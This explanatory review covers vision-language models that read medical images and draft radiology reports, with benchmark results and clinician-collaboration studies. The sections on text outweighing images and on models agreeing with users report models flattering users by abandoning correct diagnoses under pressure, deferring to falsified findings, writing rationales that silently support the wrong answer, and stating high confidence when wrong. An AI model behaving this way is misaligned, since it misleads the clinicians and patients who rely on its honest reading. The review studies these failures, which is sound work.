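A typical VLM has two parts. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of numbers, and a language model then writes text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the language model calculates what is likely to come next from those numbers, the user's prompt and the text so far. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai built such a model for X-rays. The developers first trained a language model on radiology reports.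 They then trained an encoder on about six million pairs of images and reports, so that it learned to match each image with its own report rather than with a similarly worded but wrong one. Finally, they trained the combined system on questions and answers about images.

A sentence in a model's output can reflect the image or only the usual wording of radiology reports, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone. For example, many chest X-ray reports contain the phrase "no pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lung. A model may write this because the phrase usually comes at that point in a report, even if the image encoder has captured little about whether fluid is present.

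Vision-language models can answer many questions about medical images without seeing the images. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 67% of questions from a Japanese radiology board exam without the images and 72% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which leading models earned top scores on medical image tests without any images, and described images they had not received.

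### Five models in an emergency department

AI-written draft reports looked promising early on. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) found that emergency physicians rated AI reports on 500 chest X-rays as about as accurate as radiologists' reports. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs on X-rays from 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms. Specialists rated the reports, and the study used chest CTs taken the same day for every patient as a further check.

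The models received one frontal image per patient, with no medical history or earlier scans. Three chest radiologists rated the models' reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing the source of each, which gave 1,434 ratings per source.

| Source of the report | Unacceptable miss that matters clinically | Usable with minor edits at most | Content that one frontal image cannot support | Clear language |
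|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

Clear writing was no guide to accuracy. MedVersa and Lingshu got the best ratings for language and had the most unacceptable misses.

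AIRead, the only commercial model in the study, did better than the radiologists. But the radiologists wrote their reports during ordinary shifts, and the median length was five words. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024. After that, a national doctors' strike left specialists covering the emergency department on top of their normal work. The two senior authors also own shares in AIRead's maker, and one is its chief technical officer. A colleague with no ties to the company controlled and analysed the data.

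The CT scans show that AIRead's advantage came partly from reporting findings more readily. For lung opacities (cloudy areas that may be pneumonia), its sensitivity was 77.8% and its specificity 70.6%, compared with 60.7% and 85.1% for the radiologists. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the measure Povyakalo and colleagues used for mammogram readers, was 0.48 for AIRead and 0.46 for the radiologists. For pleural effusion, AIRead was clearly better, at 0.60 compared with 0.41. MedGemma found almost as many of the opacities as AIRead but also reported opacities in more than half of the patients who had none. Its reports had a median length of 275 words, so a radiologist would have had a lot of text to check.

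Detection varied most for rare findings. Nine patients had a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest, which can be an emergency. The radiologists and AIRead each reported seven, MAIRA-2 five, MedVersa four, MedGemma two and Lingshu none.

### What the errors look like

Some of these errors have a close counterpart in CAD, and others are new.

| Error in a VLM's text | Closest counterpart in CAD |
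|---|---|
| Disease missed and described as normal or harmless | Cancer left unmarked |
| Invented finding | False mark |
| Wrong side or place | Mark only on a harmless area |
| Wrong severity | None, though a deep-learning detector can give a wrong score |
| Invented comparison with an earlier scan | None |
| Correct finding with a wrong diagnosis | None, because CAD left the diagnosis to the reader |

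One of the pneumothoraces that Lingshu left out was large, in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. Other models explicitly call a disease harmless. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) showed two leading general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a melanoma on a patient's ear. Both identified it as a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and answered that the patient could be discharged. Some mammogram readers took the absence of a CAD mark as a reason to dismiss a finding, whereas these models give the reader a written reason to dismiss the specific spot that caused concern.

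Draft reports also seem to be weaker when the image is abnormal. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts compared chest X-ray reports by a version of MedGemma with the original reports. They rated the model's report as equal or better for 68% of normal X-rays, but only 49% of abnormal ones.

The invented findings in the Seoul study included a breathing tube that Lingshu reported in a woman with fever and a pneumothorax that MedVersa reported in a man who had fluid around his lung and heart. Unlike CAD, which put its false marks on something visible in the image, a VLM can report an object when nothing in the image resembles it. A radiologist can rule out an invented breathing tube at a glance, but an invented faint opacity is much harder to dismiss.

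Mistakes about location can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reports that on a scan showing acute appendicitis, GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix reliably and diagnosed a different bowel disease. Unlike a CAD mark, a phrase such as "nodule in the left lower lobe" leaves the reader to find the spot. A reader who finds nothing there may not know whether the nodule is elsewhere or does not exist.

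*ABRA* (2026) tests models that operate an image viewer and scores them separately on locating findings and rating severity. When given the correct findings, most models could mark them in the viewer almost perfectly. Without that help, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest for marking findings, at 0.25 out of 1, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.02. For assigning BI-RADS categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.50 and GPT-5.4 0.32. Wrong categories matter because radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed them.

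Some reports by MAIRA-2 and Lingshu compared the X-ray with an earlier one, although the models had received only one image. MedVersa even added a statement about communication with a physician. Lim and colleagues explain that MAIRA-2 was designed to work with earlier scans and the reason for the examination. It had probably learned that reports contain comparisons and wrote them even without an earlier scan. An invented "unchanged" could be dangerous because it makes a new abnormality look like an old one that needs no action. A radiologist has to open the earlier scan to check the comparison.

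In the last type of error, the model describes a real finding but misinterprets it. MedGemma reported the 26-year-old man's pneumothorax but described the lung tissue squeezed by the air as a possible tumour, infection or fluid. GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 of Lynch's 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads. Those patients would still have been kept for treatment or a biopsy, so a wrong diagnosis does not always lead to the wrong next step.

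### When text outweighs the image

Radiologists usually read an image together with the reason for the examination and the patient's history. A VLM can also use this information, but it may rely on it so heavily that the image hardly affects its answer.

Restrepo and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal. They gave the models each image with clinical text, then replaced either the image or the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

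| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% |
| Image swapped | 82% | 82% |
| Text swapped | 18% | 17% |

When the text was swapped, the models followed the misleading text, so their accuracy fell far below the 50% that guessing would give. At least 78% of GPT-5's correct answers must have become wrong.

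Following the text can be reasonable. If the text is right 83% of the time, the image reading is right 67% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the text will be right in about 71% of the cases where they disagree. The models had no warning that the researchers had made the text unreliable. But the same figures mean the image added nothing to accuracy. A clinician who enters a suspected diagnosis and gets it back in the draft may think the image confirmed it, when the model only repeated the request.

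Irrelevant text did much less harm to the leading models. When the researchers added five unrelated reports, such as those on a knee X-ray or a brain scan, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, fell from 85% to 71%.

A false finding from another source can also change a model's correct answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After each answer, they supplied a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence from "a radiologist". Claude Opus 5 initially answered 13 questions correctly. It changed one of those answers after the tool's false finding and ten after the radiologist's.

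The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the radiologist's sentence arrived as an ordinary message in the conversation, while the model had to call the tool to get its result. Opus 5 also gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it mostly ignored the tool rather than judging it well. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, changed 15 of its 18 correct answers after the tool's false finding and 16 after the radiologist's.

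The models' rationales almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as having its normal dome shape. After the false claim, it described overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. Someone who read only the second rationale would find specific image details that supported the wrong answer.

### Models that agree with their users

Users can mislead a model by telling it what they think. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users "sycophancy". Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *EchoBench*, using 2,122 medical images and multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis. They added a wrong suggestion from a supposed patient, medical student or physician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the suggested answer 46% of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it 59% of the time. Two of the four medical models, LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med-VL, chose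 it about 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more likely to choose the wrong answer when a student cited a senior doctor (67%) than when a patient cited friends or family (49%).

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials, and some answers would have matched the wrong suggestion even without it. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 34% of the questions when given no suggestion. Even if all of those errors had matched the suggestion, its answers would have had to change from right to wrong on another 25% of the questions to reach 59%.

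Small models, at least, give up more correct answers when a user keeps objecting. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user disputed correct answers for up to ten turns. The four open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, gave up 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, with rates from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across all versions of the test, about two-thirds of the changes came after the first objection.

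Some of the scripted users also attached a forged prescription with the wrong diagnosis. When the user simply insisted, the forgery raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up from 45.9% to 89.6%. When the user claimed support from specialists, the forgery lowered the share that Qwen3-VL-8B gave up from 77.7% to 50.9%. A model can also give a sensible explanation and then an answer that doesn't follow from it. In one conversation about a CT scan with both kidneys in view, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but changed its correct answer in the same reply.

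Agreement from a model like this adds little as a second opinion. Suppose a clinician makes 100 diagnoses and 20 are wrong. An independent second reader agrees with 76 of the 80 correct diagnoses and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so the clinician can be 95% confident in a diagnosis the reader supports. The reader also questions the remaining 16 errors. If a model agrees with the same 76 correct diagnoses but accepts wrong ones at GPT-4.1's rate in *EchoBench*, it supports about 12 of the 20 errors and questions only about 8. The clinician should then be about 86% confident in a diagnosis the model supports. If the model always agreed, the clinician's confidence would stay at the original 80%.

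When a model echoes a clinician's diagnosis, their errors also overlap more. A model that might have caught the clinician's mistake from the image alone can repeat it just because the clinician mentioned a diagnosis first.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Users could use a model's stated confidence to judge when to doubt its answer, but only if it is lower when the model is wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave 95% confidence when it mistook one of Lynch's melanomas for a basal cell carcinoma. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) also found that the stability of a model's verdict does not depend on how well the verdict is grounded in the image, so a firm answer is not necessarily based on the image.

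A larger test, RadLE 2.0, scored both accuracy and confidence on 200 radiology cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone fully confident in every answer would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match the model.

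Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it did not get the highest score because it was too often confident when wrong. Open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to leave to a human, so models can avoid this problem.

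### Where the models stood in late 2026

General-purpose models have improved quickly on difficult radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested models on 50 such cases. In September 2025, GPT-5 diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 83% for radiologists. It did better on MRI (45%) than on X-rays (31%) or CT (22%). Two months later, Datta and colleagues measured 51% for Gemini 3 Pro through its website and 57% on average through its programming interface, compared with 45% for radiology trainees. In RadLE 2.0 (2026), which used a different set of cases, the best models nearly matched radiologists on accuracy alone.

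Progress on radiology exams does not carry over to every kind of image. In October 2026, Lynch compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 skin lesions, each shown in a close-up photograph and a magnified view. Each model chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions. An image classifier with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained further on about 68,000 skin images, got 62%. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 25 basal cell carcinomas but gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions in all. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified only 8 of the 30 melanomas, Claude Fable 5.1 identified 11 and the classifier identified 13. Doctors had already found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, so the models would probably do better on ordinary moles. The classifier had trained on images from the same archive as the test, though not on the test lesions or other photographs of the same patients.

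Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only model built for radiology to reach the pass mark on a simulated British radiology exam in its maker's July 2026 tests. Mall and colleagues also cite outside evaluations of its predecessor, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2025 comparison, evaluators found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's draft reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. In another study, it hallucinated less often than any other model tested. Its rate was 5.7%, about half that of Gemini 2.5 (10.8%). MedRAX had a rate of 53.8%, and MAIRA-2's was 19.3%, close to its 17.4% in the Seoul study. Neither version of Harrison.Rad was cleared for clinical use anywhere when Mall and colleagues' report came out.

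Small differences between report-writing models on a leaderboard mean little. Most leaderboards use a program to compare each draft with one radiologist's report, and radiologists describe the same findings in different ways. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the radiologists' reports in other styles in *Reporting Practice Matters*, and specialists judged that 98.8% of the rewrites kept the same clinical meaning. Shortening the description of normal findings in these reference reports moved a model called CheXOne from third place to first on one common measure, although its drafts had not changed.

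## Clinicians working with vision-language models

These errors matter less if the clinician using the model catches them, but few studies have measured how often that happens. The most direct one comes from Seoul National University Hospital and appeared in *Radiology* on 11 August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song as the study's leader, while RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* names Taehee Lee.

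### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's weekly teaching series. The cases included X-rays and CT, MRI and PET scans. Readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first alone and then with a suggested diagnosis and written rationale from one of two models. GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the same details and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. The researchers wanted both accurate and inaccurate advice to see how readers handled each.

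Only GPT-4o worked as a VLM, since GPT-5 never saw an image. AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with the rise from 27% to 76%, but GPT-5 is also a newer and stronger model. A study by Song and colleagues in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* (AJR) made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of input to the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. According to the medical education site Omnicuris, the model was right 63.9% of the time when given readers' descriptions and 52.7% when given the images. A good description helps, but probably by much less than the 49 points in the Seoul study.

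The Seoul researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The table applies these ratios to a hypothetical starting rate of 40% for each outcome. For example, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise the number of wrong suggestions a reader accepts from 40 in 100 to about 53.

| What changes | Outcome | Odds ratio | New rate, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 | 34% |
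| Better rationale | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 53% |
| More expert reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 26% |
| More confident reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 35% |

The researchers scored each rationale out of 5, so the ratios for rationales presumably apply to a difference of one point. A better rationale made readers more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, and the effect was larger when it was wrong. Expertise roughly offset the effect of one extra point of rationale quality. At the rates in the table, an expert would accept a better-argued wrong suggestion 38% of the time, about as often as a less expert reader would accept a wrong suggestion with a weaker argument.

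Whether better rationales help overall depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, if a model with 76% accuracy makes 100 suggestions, rationales that are one point better would lead a reader to accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones. At 27% accuracy, the reader would accept one or two more correct suggestions and about ten more wrong ones. The two effects balance at an accuracy of about 71%. The exact figure depends on the assumed 40%, and accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't lower the score if the reader would have been wrong anyway. But a developer who improves a model's writing without improving its diagnoses could easily make its users less accurate.

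One of the study's cases was a 50-year-old woman with a lump on the front of her chest wall. She had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining around the lungs), a type of tumour that is usually benign. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and four of the five readers accepted it. The model's rationale, which scored 4 out of 5, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Those features could fit either tumour, so a reader who checked each one against the scan might have found nothing wrong. Some of the four may also have favoured sarcoma before they saw the suggestion.

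A good rationale had the opposite effect on readers in the case of a 61-year-old man with diabetes, a cough and shortness of breath. Three of five readers first gave a wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and cited a ring-shaped pattern on the CT scans and fast-growing cavities. All five readers then chose the right answer. This rationale scored 5 out of 5 and the one for the sarcoma scored 4, so readers could hardly have told the two apart by the quality of the writing.

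The model's stated confidence was a better guide. The researchers also measured "adequate interaction", which seems to mean accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, usually called appropriate reliance. The odds ratio for this was 3.82 for higher model confidence and 2.06 for higher reader expertise. If readers otherwise made good decisions half the time, these would raise the rate to 79% and 67% respectively. Confidence mattered somewhat less to expert readers. But the figure for confidence may mean only that the models were more confident when they were right, so that readers who followed them did well without judging the suggestions any better. In that case, the result would not carry over to models that are often confident when wrong, as several were in the radiology tests described earlier.

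Although GPT-5 performed better, most of the evidence about wrong advice probably comes from GPT-4o. The published examples suggest that five readers used each model. If all of them read all 100 cases, they saw about 365 wrong suggestions from GPT-4o and 120 from GPT-5. So the finding that good writing makes errors more persuasive rests largely on a model that read the images itself but was much weaker than the models of late 2026. The cases were also harder than ordinary work, and readers had a list of answers that included the right one, a reminder they would not have in a clinic. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also tested rationales, randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to different formats of explanation.

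### Radiologists, residents and other doctors

Dratsch and colleagues had already found that experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong BI-RADS categories. The Seoul result extends this to diagnoses that come with reasons. The AJR study shows that experts also have less to gain from correct advice. In that study, five thoracic radiologists and five residents (doctors still training in radiology) read 93 difficult chest cases. According to OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026), each reader chose a diagnosis and wrote a description of the findings, and Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from that text alone.

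With the model's list, the residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, according to Omnicuris. The specialists' accuracy did not change significantly. Given the residents' descriptions, the model alone was right 60.4% of the time, so the residents did better with the list than either they or the model did alone. They must have kept or found the right diagnosis in some cases where the model's first suggestion was wrong.

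*The Expertise Paradox*, a study led by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich, included doctors from outside radiology. Twelve readers described 40 brain MRI scans and named their three most likely diagnoses, then revised them after seeing suggestions that GPT-4.1 had made from their descriptions. The researchers later gave the same descriptions to two other models. AuntMinnieEurope reports how often the three diagnoses included the right one:

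| Readers | Alone | With GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of the three models on these readers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (4) | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8% to 83.8% |
| Radiology residents (4) | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8% to 77.6% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents (4) | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2% to 67.1% |

The neurology and neurosurgery residents, the least experienced group, gained 19 points, far more than the neuroradiologists, whose 4-point gain could be due to chance. But the residents still scored slightly below all three models. If the researchers scored models and readers the same way, the residents would have done a little better by copying GPT-4.1's suggestions. The neuroradiologists did better with help than any of the models, so they were contributing something beyond the models' suggestions.

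In both studies, the model depended on what the reader had noticed. If a resident misses a second lesion and doesn't describe it, the model can't take it into account. In the brain study, independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions the most correct and complete. The doctors who most needed a second opinion therefore got a less accurate one that was likely to repeat their mistakes. A model that reads the image itself could detect what the doctor missed, but Gemini 3.0 Pro was less accurate when it worked that way.

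These average gains do not show how often the models misled anyone. The radiology residents in the brain study made about 160 diagnoses, so the gain of nearly 15 points amounts to about 24 more correct ones. They could have corrected 24 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 34 and changed ten correct diagnoses to wrong ones. AJR (2026) notes in introducing its own study that these models can either improve or hinder performance.

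The difference between groups matters for where hospitals use these tools. A neurologist who looks at a scan at night, before any radiologist has reported it, would probably gain a lot from a good suggestion but is also less able than a radiologist to recognise a bad one. A radiologist who reads the scan the next morning can still correct the error, but by then the patient may have started treatment.

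### Editing a draft instead of weighing a mark

When a vision-language model drafts the report, any errors it makes stay there unless the radiologist corrects them, whereas a diagnosis shown in a separate window enters the report only if the radiologist adds it.

| Computer's error | If the reader does nothing about a mark | If the reader does nothing about a draft |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | It stays out of the report | It goes into the signed report |
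| Missed disease | The reader's own finding still goes into the report, if there is one | The signed report states that the area is normal |

A false CAD mark could do harm only if the reader acted on it, but a false sentence in a draft report stays there unless the reader finds and deletes it. Commission errors may therefore be more common with drafts than with CAD marks.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compare editing an AI draft with correcting a trainee's report, which senior radiologists do every day. The comparison is only partly fair, because a senior radiologist gets to know a particular trainee's weaknesses. An AI draft may also report a breathing tube in a patient who has none, an error a trainee is unlikely to make.

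Many radiologists also start from a template that describes a healthy patient, with sentences such as "no pleural effusion", and change whatever does not apply. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) compared AI drafts with such a template. When a draft omitted a disease, its sentence about that part of the body could be identical to the one in the template. However, a radiologist knows that the template is not based on the patient's scan, and may assume that "no pleural effusion" in the draft is a finding from it.

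Three other studies have tested drafts or parts of drafts. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues gave five radiologists reports by AIRead, the commercial model that did best in the Seoul emergency department comparison (AuntMinnie, *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*). Tanno, Barrett and colleagues had radiologists assess reports by Flamingo-CXR, then developed a way for clinicians to work with those that contained errors (*Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, 2025). Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues tested a model that suggests pieces of text while the radiologist writes (*Enhancing Radiology Workflows Through Collaborative AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Reporting*, 2026).

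| Study | Material | Time per report | Separate results for wrong drafts | Errors that survived editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 readers, 20 chest CTs, simulated drafts | 573 to 435 s (median) | Yes, but too few to show a difference | No count of the planted errors |
| Hong and colleagues | 5 radiologists, 758 chest X-rays | 34.2 to 19.8 s | None reported | None reported |
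| Tanno and colleagues | Radiologist panel, chest X-rays | None reported | Editing covered only reports with errors | None reported |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | 3 radiologists, 50 chest X-rays | 7.8% shorter, possibly chance | None reported | None reported |

None of these studies reports the share of a draft's errors that remain when the radiologist signs it, which is the most useful number for judging automation bias.

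### How many planted errors could have survived

Acosta and colleagues came closest to measuring automation bias, because they knew where the errors were. They had GPT-4 turn the original radiologists' reports into drafts and plant one to three errors in half of the drafts, including invented and omitted findings. One qualified radiologist and two residents each read all 20 scans, starting from a draft for half of the scans and from the template for the rest. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

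That reviewer found 0.27 errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, or about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, so there were at least 15 planted errors and perhaps as many as 45. At most eight of these can have remained as errors that the reviewer considered significant. The readers therefore either corrected at least about half of the planted errors or left in some that the reviewer missed or thought unimportant.

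This is mildly reassuring, but the other half of the drafts contained no planted errors and came from reports that a radiologist had already written. Those drafts gave the readers an almost complete set of correct findings, which no real model can guarantee. If all eight errors were in the 15 or so reports with faulty drafts, those reports would average 0.53 errors each, more than with the template. Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference for those reports alone, but with so few reports they could easily have missed a real difference.

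The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not. This made an invented nodule hard to overlook, but readers could find an omitted one only by searching the scan. The total would not show whether readers corrected most of the invented findings but few of the omitted ones.

The three readers used the drafts differently. One cut the average time per scan from 717 to 398 seconds and another from 361 to 322, while the third went from 947 to 1,015. An average saving of 24% in median time can therefore obscure the difference between a reader who rechecks everything and one who mostly signs the drafts. Acosta and three other researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company in this business.

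### What faster and more uniform reports can hide

The radiologists in Hong's study took 42% less time with AIRead's drafts. In a subset of 258 X-rays, their sensitivity also rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). This is good evidence that the drafts reminded radiologists of findings they would otherwise have left out. All of them read without drafts first, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Some of the researchers worked for AIRead's maker.

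One X-ray in the study shows how a draft affects wording. Three of the five radiologists reported a nodule when they read the X-ray without the draft. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", small scars typically left by an old infection. When the radiologists had the draft, four used its term and only one still mentioned a nodule. A clinician may order another scan after reading "nodule" but probably not after reading "calcifications".

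The draft may have spared the patient a needless scan, or four radiologists may have repeated its mistake. Either way, the radiologists' disagreement largely disappeared, and such disagreement can be a useful sign that a finding is uncertain. Agreement between reports also rose slightly across the whole study. A second radiologist's check of a difficult case is less useful if both radiologists started from the same draft.

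Tanno and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists are more likely to make errors on X-rays where the AI's draft is wrong, even when they have not seen the draft. Their panel compared Flamingo-CXR's reports with clinicians' original reports. For X-rays of inpatients and outpatients, both reports had a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the AI's report had one in 22.8%, and only the clinician's had one in 14.0%. In total, the AI's report had an error in 47.6% of cases and the clinician's in 38.8%. If the AI's and clinicians' errors were unrelated, both reports would have one in about 18.5% of cases, six points fewer than the panel found.

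When the AI's report contained a significant error, the clinician's report did too about 52% of the time, compared with 27% when the AI's report had none. The two reports did not necessarily contain the same error, and panels may simply disagree more about difficult images. But a radiologist who edits a faulty draft will often be working on an image that other radiologists also find hard. The panel rated the AI's report at least as good as the clinician's in 94% of cases without important abnormal findings, compared with 77.7% of all inpatient and outpatient cases.

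Huang and colleagues report that radiologists in that study preferred the clinicians' reports to the edited AI drafts in one collection of images, but not in the other. They point out that hospitals also differ in how they write reports, so the preference does not necessarily mean that the edited drafts still contained errors.

In Pellegrini and colleagues' study, radiologists could accept, change or reject each suggestion. The time saving was clearest for complex reports (18%) and largest, up to 27%, for radiologists who accepted many suggestions. Text that a radiologist rewrites saves no time, so radiologists save more time when they change less. A high acceptance rate is not proof of automation bias, because good suggestions should be accepted, but a hospital that rewards speed gives its radiologists a reason to check less.

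Pellegrini and colleagues found no drop in report quality, but they measured it with software. Jeong and colleagues showed that style can strongly affect such measures, so a report that closely follows the model's usual wording but lacks one small finding could still score well.

### Twelve thousand drafts at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues introduced a model's draft reports into daily work at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists there used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays, about four in five of which were chest X-rays. The model, small by current standards, took about three seconds to produce a draft from the image, an earlier image, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name.

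The researchers compared these reports with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using the model. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists without the model showed no such change over the period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the drop. The radiologists who used the model also edited its drafts. They typically made about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and about 63 for other X-rays, although many of these changes may have been stylistic.

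Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They rated the two groups about equal in clinical accuracy and found no difference in the number of omissions or other types of error. Northwestern's radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without.

These results make a large loss of quality unlikely. But the review could not detect several things that matter for automation bias.

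The study was too small to detect a moderate increase in rare errors. With 400 reports in each group, a doubling of serious errors from 8 to 16 could still be due to chance. The reviewers also disagreed about the accuracy of nearly four in ten reports, which makes small differences even harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues compared reports written with drafts to reports written without them, but for different patients. No radiologist independently reported on an image that a colleague had read with a draft, so nobody can tell which findings the colleague would have reported alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest having two radiologists read the same images. Radiologists could also choose when to use the drafts, and might have avoided them for unusual cases.

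The reviewers had no CT scans or later diagnoses to check the reports against. A reviewer looking at the same X-ray can overlook the same faint opacity as the radiologist and the model, and will then rate the report as correct. Later corrections are an even weaker test, because someone has to notice an error before correcting it. If another hospital finds a missed tumour a year later, the original report may never be corrected.

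A separate test of the drafts has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues used the model's text to flag unexpected pneumothoraces, but did not show the alerts to clinicians. The system flagged 24 of the 33 pneumothoraces that met their criteria and led the radiologist to call the patient's doctors. In most of the other nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax and the radiologist described a small or uncertain one. But the study used the radiologist's signed report to decide whether there was a pneumothorax, so if a radiologist who used the draft had accepted a false "no pneumothorax", the study would have recorded the model as correct.

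The same test also shows the kind of error that drafts might prevent. One patient with a large pneumothorax was sent home from the emergency department after the first reader missed it on the X-ray. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist saw the image. The system's alerts were typically ready within half a minute.

### More diagnoses of pneumonia

In a later study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists read the X-ray of each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. One edited a draft by Janus-Pro-CXR, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the other wrote the report alone. A senior radiologist then reviewed both reports and produced the final version.

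Five experts gave reports written with the model's drafts an average quality score of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for reports written without them. Radiologists who had drafts took 121 seconds on average, 27 seconds less than those who didn't. At least three of the five experts preferred the model's unedited report in only 30% of cases, and in 54% after a junior radiologist had edited it. The edits evidently improved the drafts, but nobody tallied which errors they removed.

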